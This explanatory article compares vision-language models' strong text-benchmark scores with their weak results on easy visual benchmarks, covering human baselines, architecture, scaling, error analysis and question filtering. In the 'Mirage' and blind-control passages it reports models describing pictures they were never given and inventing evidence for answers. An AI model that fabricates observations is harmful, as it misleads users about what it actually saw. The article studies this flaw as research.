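# The gap between vision-language and text benchmarks, and what it means for training on images and video

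## What do visual and text benchmarks test, and why does the difference matter for training?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes text and images, and often video, and answers in text. Researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some benchmarks consist mostly of written questions at or above the level of a graduate exam, and the best models now do well on them. Others consist of questions about pictures that almost any adult could answer by looking, and the same generation of models still makes many mistakes on these. This gap matters when developers decide whether to train on more images and video. They built these models largely on text, many of them expect good text to run short, and images and video are the obvious source of more training data.

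### An easy picture and a hard sentence

The first example in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a picture of three egg trays, with the question of how many eggs they can hold. The answer follows from the visible structure of the trays and requires no knowledge about eggs.

One hard text question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the body, embedded in the flat tendon of a tail muscle. How many paired tendons does this bone support? The question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About 14% of the questions need an image, so the exam is mainly a test of text.

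Both questions have numerical answers and are graded in nearly the same way. On HumanSightBench, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compares the final answer with the reference, ignoring any explanation, and marks it right or wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini does the same on the exam, where about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The number of attempts matters more than the choice of judge. Su and colleagues use pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right, while pass@1 allows only one attempt. A model with a one-in-three chance of being right on each independent attempt would score about 33% at pass@1 and about 70% at pass@3.

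Benchmark percentages mean little without knowing what people would score on the same questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on the exam with tools, and the best of the eight models on HumanSightBench reaches 65.6% at pass@3. These scores are fairly close, but the exam is much harder for people. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its questions, in more than a hundred subjects, and any one person would probably answer only a small part of them, whereas every HumanSightBench question had to be one that ordinary adults could solve.

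### What people score, and under what conditions

A human baseline is the score that people reach on a benchmark's questions, under conditions that its authors must state. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a demanding version, in which people and models get the same instructions, answer format and tools, and the people are a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, adds the details that a reader needs to judge the score, including how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, how long they had and what they could consult. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if its authors also explain how they obtained the human score.

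Su and colleagues used people to filter HumanSightBench's questions, not to set a baseline in this sense. Three adults independently answered each candidate question, with 60 seconds per question and permission to zoom and pan. A question normally stayed in only if all three gave the verified answer, so people score close to 100% by construction. This supports the claim that ordinary adults can solve these questions, but it doesn't show what share of the population would. The paper reports no overall human score.

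In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined visual question answering as giving an accurate natural-language answer to a free-form question about an image. They collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. They told paid online workers to imagine a "smart robot" that could recognise objects and scenes, and to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the picture.

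Ten other people then answered each question. A machine's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten had given exactly that answer, and a third of a mark for each match below that, so "tan" scored two thirds if two people had written it. Exact matching can reject correct answers, and *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of "dog" failing against a reference of "dogs". This affects people's scores too. Agrawal and colleagues measured human accuracy at 83.3% overall, but at 95.8% on yes/no questions and only 72.7% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. Some of the shortfall is probably due to wording, since "happy" and "joyful" counted as different answers. An AI judge avoids much of this problem but makes errors of its own, and Su and colleagues report no manual audit of their judge.

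The 2015 experiments included what is now called a blind control, a run without the image. People who saw only the question scored 40.8%, or 57.5% if they could also read a caption. A network given only the question reached about 50%, higher than people given only the question, probably because it had learned which answers were common. Adding the image raised the best network's score to about 58%. Most of what looked like visual skill in 2015 was therefore skill at guessing from the question. Without a blind control, a score on a visual benchmark is hard to interpret. Su and colleagues removed questions that could be solved from the text alone.

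### From a photograph to a written answer

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To answer the egg-tray question, the system has to convert the photograph into vectors too.

A vision-language model begins by cutting the image into square patches. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allow at most 1,536 per image, because their models can handle only about 4,000 tokens at once. An image of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels uses all 1,536 patches. A 12-megapixel photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels must first be shrunk to roughly 1,450 by 1,090. An egg cup 90 pixels wide in the original photograph would then be about 33 pixels wide, barely wider than one patch.

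A network called the vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors that describe what they contain. Developers usually train it beforehand. Two widely used encoders are SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A projection layer then converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model expects. This layer can be very simple. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses linear layers, which only multiply and add. The results are visual tokens, vectors that each stand for a piece of the image and that the language model can process alongside the tokens of the question.

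The language model then takes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. In Tong and colleagues' design, each visual token can use information from every other token of the same image, while a text token can use only what came before it. The language model in such a system never receives the original pixels, so if the shrinking or the encoder has blurred two egg cups into one, later reasoning cannot recover the count from those tokens.

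Video goes through the same process one frame at a time. Tong and colleagues take one frame per second and scale it to 224 by 224 pixels. The variant of their model that works on raw pixels splits each frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 tokens per frame. At that rate, ten minutes of video would come to more than 150,000 tokens. This volume makes video attractive to people who are worried about running out of tokens, but processing it could take a lot of compute.

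### Joining vision to language late, or training on both from the start

Most current systems use late fusion. Developers take a language model already trained on text, attach a vision encoder through a projection layer, and continue training on images with text. This avoids the expense of training a new language model. Wu and colleagues point to an asymmetry as the drawback. The language model and vision encoder learned separately, from different data and towards different goals, and have to adapt to each other afterwards.

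In native multimodal pretraining, developers train one model from scratch on text and images together, though the model may still include a pretrained part. Tong and colleagues train their main network from scratch, but by default they feed it images through a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder whose weights stay fixed during training. Wu and colleagues use no pretrained encoder, and a single layer maps image patches directly to tokens.

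This difference affects how well we can measure what visual data contributes. Suppose a late-fusion model answers a question about a picture of a bridge correctly. It may have learned about bridges from the images, or from the text its language model was trained on earlier. Tong and colleagues say they started from scratch because knowledge inherited from a language model makes it hard to tell what the model learned from joint training. This cleaner experiment has to be run at a smaller scale. Tong and colleagues' default model uses 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for each token, and Wu and colleagues had 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones to train on. Conclusions about much larger models have to be extrapolated from these results.

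### Loss, scaling laws and the shortage of text

Extrapolation requires a quantity that changes smoothly, and the usual choice is pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Averaged over billions of tokens, the loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

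Images can also have a loss, but it may differ in kind from text loss. Tong and colleagues add random noise to an image's tokens, train the model to recover the clean version, and measure the squared error. A 0.1 drop in that error can't be equated with a 0.1 drop in text loss because the two have no common unit. This is one reason why any claim that an image is "worth" so many words should come with the measure used.

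A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. Researchers train a range of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a larger training run. The curve typically has a floor, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above it. If one such increase cuts that excess from 1.0 to 0.8, the next cuts it to 0.64. Because the returns diminish predictably, developers can plan for them.

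Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less data. The split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. As budgets grow, the optimal amount of data grows too, and the supply of text becomes a problem.

Tong and colleagues give two arguments for training on images and video. The first is that high-quality text is finite and nearly exhausted, while the visual world offers an "endless stream" of signal. The second is that text is a lossy compression of reality that leaves out much of its physics and geometry. The first argument could hold even if a model learned far less from a visual token than from a text token, provided there were enough visual tokens. The second is a bolder claim, because it implies that visual data would teach a model things that more text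 would not. Both arguments are reasons to run experiments, and "endless stream" is not an estimate of how much visual data is available.

### What a developer would need to know

A developer needs evidence that visual data will help before spending a large budget on it. We call visual data a reliable scaling input if it passes three tests.

1. Its returns are predictable. From a series of small runs, the developer can forecast with reasonable accuracy what a larger run with more images or video will achieve.
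2. The returns reach the abilities that the developer wants. Loss on images can fall steadily while the model gets no better at counting egg cups, let alone at reasoning in text. Improvement in one kind of task caused by training on another kind of data is called transfer, and only tests of the task itself can establish it.
3. The supply is large enough at a bearable cost. The cost includes the computing power that the same budget could have spent on text. A natural unit here is text-equivalent value, the number of text tokens that would give the same improvement on a stated measure as one visual token. A huge stock of video with a tiny text-equivalent value may add little.

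Passing one of the three tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Video could be abundant, and its loss could follow a regular curve, while the model only got better at predicting video. Predictable loss is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because every training run produces loss values. Wu and colleagues fit their laws to training loss partly because they think multimodal data lacks solid validation measures.

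The weak scores on easy pictures have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for training. Visual data may teach a model little per token, which would make it a poor replacement for text. Or models may have had too little visual data, or received it too late, after the language model had already taken shape, in which case more visual training would help where scores are weak. Both explanations predict errors like the wrong number of eggs, so the benchmark score cannot decide between them. Su and colleagues note that a low score corresponds to a gap in capability, and that finding out whether more data would close it takes a training experiment.

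## How far behind people are the best models on easy visual questions?

People answer more than nine in ten easy visual questions correctly, and the best models answer roughly half. This estimate comes from three benchmarks published in 2026, BabyVision (January), Humanity's Sixth Sense (October) and HumanSightBench (November). Their questions and scoring differ, so averaging their results would make little sense. The best model scores well below people on all three, but the gap depends heavily on the kind of question. On HumanSightBench, the same model solves 83% of the questions in one category and 32% in another.

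### Puzzles from children's textbooks

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) picked about 100 example images from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar ones. The resulting benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types. Some ask for the one figure in a grid that differs from the rest, or for the shadow that matches a coloured figure. Others ask where a line ends after crossing several others, or how many blocks make up a stack. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer.

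Sixteen adults worked through the whole set and averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. All sixteen people had at least a bachelor's degree, so they don't represent adults in general. They found a few types of puzzle harder, scoring 80% on finding identical figures and 78% on unfolded cubes.

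Chen and colleagues also tested children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with twenty in each group. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than typical six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the average three-year-old. This comparison is much weaker than the one with adults. The children all came from one school, and because they had only one 45-minute class period, they took just 20 of the 388 questions. The gap with six-year-olds therefore amounts to about four questions. The abstract compares the model's 49.7% with the performance of six-year-olds, but that score comes from the full set, which no child took.

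### Questions about what a picture implies

The second benchmark comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks require the viewer to infer something the picture doesn't show, such as what happened just before, whether an object would fit somewhere, or what a person intends. Guo, Gu and colleagues wanted questions that couldn't be answered just by looking more closely, so they rejected any task whose answer became obvious in a close-up of the right part of the image. There are 522 tasks, 288 about single images and 234 about video clips. Half of the clips last longer than 76 seconds, and the longest runs for 28 minutes.

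Models answer in their own words. Claude Opus 5 compares each answer with a list of required points written by people and marks it correct only if it contains all of them. Most tasks have just one required point. When Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade the answers of five of the tested systems, the graders' scores for each system differed by at most 3.6 points.

Twenty annotators answered the same tasks as the models, also in free form, and scored 93.1%. The counts in the paper imply one human answer per task, so the human baseline comes from 522 answers, about 36 of them wrong. The annotators marked 63 answers as unsure, and 85.7% of those were right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, averaged over three attempts at its highest reasoning setting. The median model scored 30.9% and the weakest 21.0%. Without the image or video, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%,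 so guessing explains little of its score.

Of the 25 models, 23 scored lower on video than on still images. The average drop across all 25 was 7.3 points, compared with about 2 points for people. Questions about social situations were the hardest area for most models. Models averaged 24.4% on these questions and 34.1% on the rest, while people scored 89.1% on the social questions.

### Basic perception on a larger scale

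HumanSightBench, the source of the egg-tray question, is the largest of the three benchmarks, with 2,876 questions about single images. GPT-6 Astra is again the best model, with 65.6%. Comparing this score with its 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense doesn't show which test is harder for the model, because Su and colleagues report pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct. The model's average over single attempts could be anywhere from about 22%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6%, if it got each of them right every time.

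| | BabyVision | Humanity's Sixth Sense | HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Questions | 388, on images | 522, on images and video | 2,876, on images |
| People | 94.1% (16 adults) | 93.1% (20 annotators) | no overall score; normally all three adult reviewers had to solve a question |
| Best model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% |
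| Scoring | average of three attempts | average of three attempts | at least one of three attempts correct |

The BabyVision score in the table is for a model from the end of 2025, while the other two scores are for models that were current in autumn 2026.

### What the models answered

One image in Humanity's Sixth Sense shows a long library shelf full of law journals. The question is whether two more white volumes, the same size as those already there, would fit in front of a light blue book, before the separator. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the light blue book stands almost against the separator. The reference answer is yes, because there is a gap between the white and orange books and another beside the light blue one, and pushing the books to the left and standing them upright would make plenty of room.

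Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a launch page by one of the two companies behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, no, on all three attempts. Nine identical mistakes are too many to be bad luck. Anyone who has put books on a shelf knows that the others will slide along, but the models apparently judged only the last gap as it stood. The wording may be part of the problem, though. The question asks about the space in front of one particular book, and a person who took that literally, without moving anything, might also say no.

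Another task shows a shop front with a "WAL-MART" sign and a stop sign. The question is whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, on the grounds that the two are vertically aligned. The reference answer is no, since the stop sign isn't directly below the letter. The model seems to have treated objects that line up in the photograph as if they lined up in space. Guo and colleagues attribute 9% of all failures, and 15% of those on still images, to this kind of mistake.

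Su and colleagues describe failures on questions that require less imagination. In one, the models had to extract the text from an image of a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra, Seed-Evolving, Qwen-3.8-Max and Kimi K2.6 each had three attempts, and all twelve answers were "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, which is the word one would expect in such a bubble.

The models' errors are less consistent when they count. In a picture full of coloured rings, 106 have the same colour as a marked one. GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121, and totals across the same four models ranged from 16 to 171. The models' written reasoning went through the image region by region and listed coordinates for the rings, which made the counts look like measurements even though they changed between attempts. The task is simple, but counting 106 rings in the minute each human reviewer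 was allowed is hard, so it only loosely fits the description of a question people can answer just by looking.

### Sorting the errors

Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify the 8,573 wrong answers that 24 of their 25 models gave on the first attempt. For each answer, it chose a main cause from a list of eleven, which the researchers had grouped into three families.

- Perception accounts for 53% of the failures. Here the model misread something visible, for example which way a person was facing or how large an object was.
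- Inference about what the scene doesn't show accounts for 41%. This family includes misjudged motives, hidden quantities and sequences of events.
- Logic accounts for 5%. The model had the facts right and drew the wrong conclusion.

In the remaining 0.6% of cases, the model gave no definite answer. Perception accounts for 66% of the failures on still images, while inference accounts for 57% on video, and the most common single cause there is that the model missed the decisive cue.

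These percentages are less reliable than they look. Claude Opus 5 labelled the errors using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, which is enough to identify what is wrong with an answer but not what caused the error. For example, one photograph shows horses pulling a plough by taut chains, and GPT-6 Astra described the chains as slack. The vision encoder may have lost this detail, or the language model may have received it but not used it, and the label would be the same in both cases. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the models tested and solved only 30.5% of the tasks itself, though labelling with the reference answer is much easier than solving.

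The boundary between perception and inference is also blurry. Missing the decisive cue accounts for 21% of all failures, and the study classifies it as an inference error. But in one video the decisive cue is a woman dropping her handkerchief, and a model that overlooks the handkerchief has missed something that was on the screen. If all such misses counted as perception errors, perception's share would rise to about 74%. The study also excluded tasks that require calculation or specialist knowledge, so it tested little logic, and the small share of logic errors doesn't show that the models reason well.

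A more robust result is that on tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same labelled cause. Models from different companies seem to share weaknesses, although the labeller, which never sees the picture, may also tend to label failures on the same question similarly.

Guo and colleagues work for two companies that benefit from a large gap. Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and Elorian, which has its own models business, writes on its launch page that most current models lack fundamental visual skills. The other two benchmarks come from groups with different interests. Most of the HumanSightBench team work or have interned at ByteDance, whose own model, Seed-Evolving, came third of eight. The BabyVision team includes staff of Alibaba, Moonshot AI and StepFun, whose models all did badly on it. One company's commercial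 interest is unlikely to have produced the gap, although it may have influenced which questions Guo and colleagues asked.

### Do models lose what they cannot put into words?

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw to what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language cannot express. Words can describe a red car on a road quite well, but they are poor at conveying the exact curve of an edge or the point where two lines cross.

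In one of Chen and colleagues' puzzles, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup's line leads to the blue bin and the apple core's to the green one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the cup's line in words, first to the left, then down the outside, along the bottom and up, but ended at the green bin, having swapped the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues think the model switched to another line at a crossing. A person would follow the line by eye or with a finger, without needing to describe it.

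The scores fit this account fairly well. Models did best on puzzles with a rule that can be stated, such as a shape that rotates by a fixed amount at each step, where the best model reached 70%. On counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 20.5%, against 100% for the adults. A small training experiment is also consistent with the account. It used reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles to improve the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but the lack of any gain is what one would expect if longer verbal reasoning doesn't help a model follow a line.

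Another of their experiments fits the explanation less well. If words were the main obstacle, a system that answers by drawing on the picture should have an advantage with mazes. The researchers adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, and the best of these, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% overall but no mazes or line-connecting puzzles. Image generators have weaknesses of their own, and the researchers warn against comparing these scores directly with the others. But the result suggests that removing the need for a written answer does not solve the problem by itself.

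The explanation is also a claim about what happens inside the models, but Chen and colleagues observed only their answers and written reasoning. Visual tokens are vectors, not words, so they could in principle preserve information about a shape that has no name. Finding out whether they do would require experiments that look inside the model.

### The same models on text and on expert images

GPT-6 Astra leads both autumn benchmarks but does much better on text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of an advanced mathematics benchmark. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the model passes 54% of the tasks, while people pass 93%. Anthropic's models show a similar contrast. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement, while Guo and colleagues measured 40.8% on Humanity's Sixth Sense for the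 earlier Fable 5.1.

Ordinary adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so subtracting one of these numbers from the other makes no sense. They show that the order of difficulty is different for models than for people. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, has a human baseline that measures how few actions people need. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of the levels. So the model can outdo people on at least some tasks that need no expert knowledge, and its shortfall on easy pictures is not a general lack of common sense about new problems.

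The best models can also do well on tests that include images. MMMU is a benchmark of about 11,500 college-level questions with pictures, from 30 disciplines. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8% on it for Gemini 3 Pro, whose preview version got 49.7% on their children's puzzles. Guo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such results. In a test like MMMU, the picture mostly supplies facts that could be written out in words, and the difficulty lies in the reasoning that follows. An earlier model scored 42.9% on MMMU without any images, so some questions hardly need the picture.

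Specialist charts are a harder case because so much depends on reading the image accurately. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists results for Chartography, a test that uses the survival curves, candlestick charts and contour maps that professionals work with. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. The published table has no human score, and Surge AI sells training data, so it too benefits when tests expose weaknesses. Two of these models were also tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and both scored around 20 points higher on specialist charts than on everyday scenes. The two tests may differ in strictness, but most people would find the everyday scenes easier.

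### Where models do well

Scores on HumanSightBench vary widely by category. The table gives pass@3 for GPT-6 Astra and for the median of the eight models.

| Category | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 83.4% | 44% |
| Structured images (shapes and charts) | 722 | 82.5% | 59% |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 66.9% | 38% |
| Semantic recognition (objects, actions, colours) | 201 | 66.7% | 40% |
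| Spatial understanding | 172 | 65.1% | 50% |
| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0% | 45% |
| Grounding (mostly counting) | 164 | 31.7% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra solves 92.6% of grid questions and 89.9% of shape questions. Allowing for three attempts, the gap to people at this level is small. But few models are good at fine-grained discrimination yet. The second-best model in that category scores 67.4%, and the median is 44%.

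Nearly all the models are weakest at counting. GPT-6 Astra has the best counting score, at 27.5%, and the lowest is 4.6%. In an earlier round of the tests, all eight models failed all three attempts on the same 16% of questions. Among counting questions, the share was 62%. Their weakness at reading text is more surprising, because developers have put so much work into reading documents. The best text score is 62.7%, by Qwen-3.8-Max, though the category includes misspelled words and less common languages. Text and structured images make up 71% of the benchmark, but weighting all seven categories equally would only lower GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 65.6% to 64.9%.

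Models also have different weaknesses. Humanity's Sixth Sense has 27 tasks about what a person or object in the scene could reach. GPT-6 Astra solved 22% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59%, although GPT-6 Astra was 9 points ahead overall. The exact numbers are uncertain with so few tasks, but the large difference suggests that at least some of GPT-6 Astra's failures on these tasks don't reflect a limit that all current models share.

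The most favourable evidence comes from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026), which compared how well nine models released between 2017 and 2025 described 200 images. Half were ordinary photographs from a standard dataset, and half were film stills of people in complicated social situations. The study collected 20 human descriptions of each image, had other people choose the best one, and measured how close in meaning all the other descriptions were to it.

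In one example, a boy yelps as a nurse gives him an injection. The 2017 model described "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". A 2024 model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series described a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who reacts energetically. On the film stills, the four older models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer ones came close to the top-ranked ones. The newer models did about as well on 100 further images that had never been online, so they had probably not just memorised the films.

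Murlidaran and Eckstein also looked for five types of error. The newer models hardly ever overlooked an important object, misidentified one, invented one, or left out one they had recognised. The remaining type, spatial dependence, occurs when a model relies on different parts of the image than people do. To detect it, they covered a third of the image at a time and checked whether covering the same parts made both the models' and people's descriptions worse. This type of error did the least harm to the descriptions.

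Models do worst on the social questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, yet in the description study even older models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, described social scenes almost as well as the best human describers. The results differ because the tasks are different. About three quarters of the social questions involve video, while all the descriptions were of still images. Models were instructed to write one sentence and leave out objects that don't help to explain the scene. An object counted as missing only if the best human description mentioned it. A model can do very well on such a test without correctly identifying how many people are in the room or which way each of them is looking, and Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that models generally see as well as people.

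A social question from Humanity's Sixth Sense, about who will be served next at an ice-cream stand, requires this kind of detail. GPT-6 Astra chose a woman with curly hair in a black dress, but she was already being served, and the next customer was a bald man in a white shirt. A one-sentence description of people buying ice cream would have been correct whoever was next.

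## How much of the measured gap comes from how the tests are built?

A visual benchmark can overstate the gap between people and models if researchers drop the questions that are easy for models, and understate it if models can answer some questions without the picture. These effects are probably too small to explain the results on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where GPT-6 Astra gets only a little more than halfway from the score for guessing to the human score. On SimpleBench, a text test that people also find fairly easy, the same model does about as well as people.

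### Dropping the questions that models find easy

Su and colleagues selected questions for HumanSightBench that are easy for people, then ran models on them and dropped the ones that had become too easy for the models. Their paper doesn't include the names of the models, the cut-off for dropping a question, or the number dropped.

Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* is a set of 1,204 tasks in which models have to crop, enhance or otherwise edit images to find the answer. Specialists wrote the tasks, many of them in medicine, finance or science. Scale Labs kept a task only if at least two of three leading models failed it. The best of the first 16 models tested, a version of GPT-5, passed 18.4% of the tasks, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since reached 44.8%.

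Rules like these lower model scores even if people and models are equally able. Suppose people and three models can each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate questions, and each fails on a different random fifth.

1. Keep only the questions that people solve. That leaves 800, and people now score 100%. Each model still solves 80% of them.
2. Keep only the questions that at least two of the three models fail. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. About 83 questions remain.
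3. Test the models again on those 83. Each solves about 26 of them, or 31%.

The finished benchmark shows a 69-point gap between people and models that were equally good at the start. The example assumes that a model fails the same questions every time. If some failures were bad luck, the models would regain some of the lost points on a second test. A new model would also avoid the effect if its weaknesses were unrelated to those of the three models. But current models often fail the same questions, so filtering with some of them probably lowers the scores of others too.

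How much this filtering distorts HumanSightBench scores depends on how many questions the team dropped. If they dropped one question for every one they kept, and GPT-6 Astra could solve all the dropped ones, it would score about 83% on the unfiltered set instead of 65.6%. But filtering can't create failures, and GPT-6 Astra still got about 990 questions wrong three times in a row, even though ordinary adults had solved them within a minute. Su and colleagues warn against reading the scores as estimates of how often models go wrong in everyday use.

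Human reviewers cut the candidate tasks for Humanity's Sixth Sense from 3,466 to 522, mostly by removing tasks whose answer was plain to see in the picture or that people disagreed about. Guo and colleagues don't describe any filter based on models' answers. Removing disputed questions raises the human score and probably model scores too, since a model can't reliably match an answer that people dispute.

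### Answering without the picture

In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much eight open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, depend on the picture. They tested the models on nine benchmarks with the original picture, with a caption in its place, with a blank or random-noise image, and with no image. The table gives average accuracy on six of the benchmarks. It omits the other three because the models scored under 10% on them even with the picture, which is too low for the comparison to mean much.

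| Benchmark | With the picture | Without any picture |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| SPARKLE-Basic (distances between points) | 56.5% | 20.9% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| CountBench (counting objects) | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| RefCOCO (describing a marked region) | 73.5% | 1.6% |

Removing the pictures from MMMU lowered scores by less than 4 points, and three of the eight models did better without them. In about a third of model-benchmark pairings, the model did at least as well with a short caption as with the picture. Captions fail when the captioning model misses a detail needed to answer the question. In one CLEVR scene, it described a half-hidden yellow cube as cylindrical or rounded, and a model that correctly identified the cube from the picture answered "cylinder" from the caption.

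Larger models depended slightly less on the picture. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, models with 1 or 2 billion parameters lost 73–74% of their accuracy without the picture, and those with 30 billion lost 68–70%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a larger language model can answer more questions from what it learned in training. If so, raw scores on these benchmarks become a worse measure of vision as models grow.

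These small models averaged 78.6% on CountBench, so models can evidently count a few headsets in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, solves only 27.5% of HumanSightBench's counting questions in three attempts, but that benchmark presumably contains few questions this simple because its filter removes them.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four of the leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks, half of them medical. They sent each question as usual but left out the picture, without telling the model. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail and reasoned from the description, the behaviour the title refers to. Some of the retained accuracy comes from lucky guesses, since one benchmark consists of yes/no questions and most of the others are multiple choice.

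Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck explains less of this result, since the model must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

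Researchers built MMMU-Pro so that models would need the pictures to answer the questions. They removed the MMMU questions that text-only models could solve and made the wrong options harder to rule out. This only partly worked. In the four-option version that Asadi and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the pictures and 48% without them, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter method, which drops every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the picture. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, but much of that is luck. If three models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). The remaining questions are also biased against the models, because every model got them wrong without the picture. On a microscopy benchmark with five options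 per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, which is worse than random choice. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing the three models, but they would exaggerate the gap between models and people.

Shortcuts seem to matter most on multiple-choice tests that use expert and medical images. A high score on such a test, like Gemini 3 Pro's on MMMU, is weak evidence that a model reads images well.

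### The blind control and a corrected score

Humanity's Sixth Sense offers much less to guess from. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra all 522 questions without the image or video, its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. In these blind runs, it passed 67 questions at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. The wording of a few questions revealed part of the answer. One asked what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly suggested a flash flood or mudflow, then invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

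The blind score makes it possible to correct for guessing. Suppose a model works out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a success rate *g*. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. With *g* at 6.6%, GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% implies that it works out 50.3% of the answers, and the human score of 93.1% implies 92.6%. The ratio of these shares simplifies to

(53.6 − 6.6) / (93.1 − 6.6) = 47.0 / 86.5 ≈ 54%.

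GPT-6 Astra thus covers about 54% of the distance from guessing to the human level. Dividing its raw score by the human score gives 58%, so correcting for guessing makes little difference here. The correction is much larger on MMMU-Pro, where the formula for *k* lowers GPT-5.1's score from 76% to 54%.

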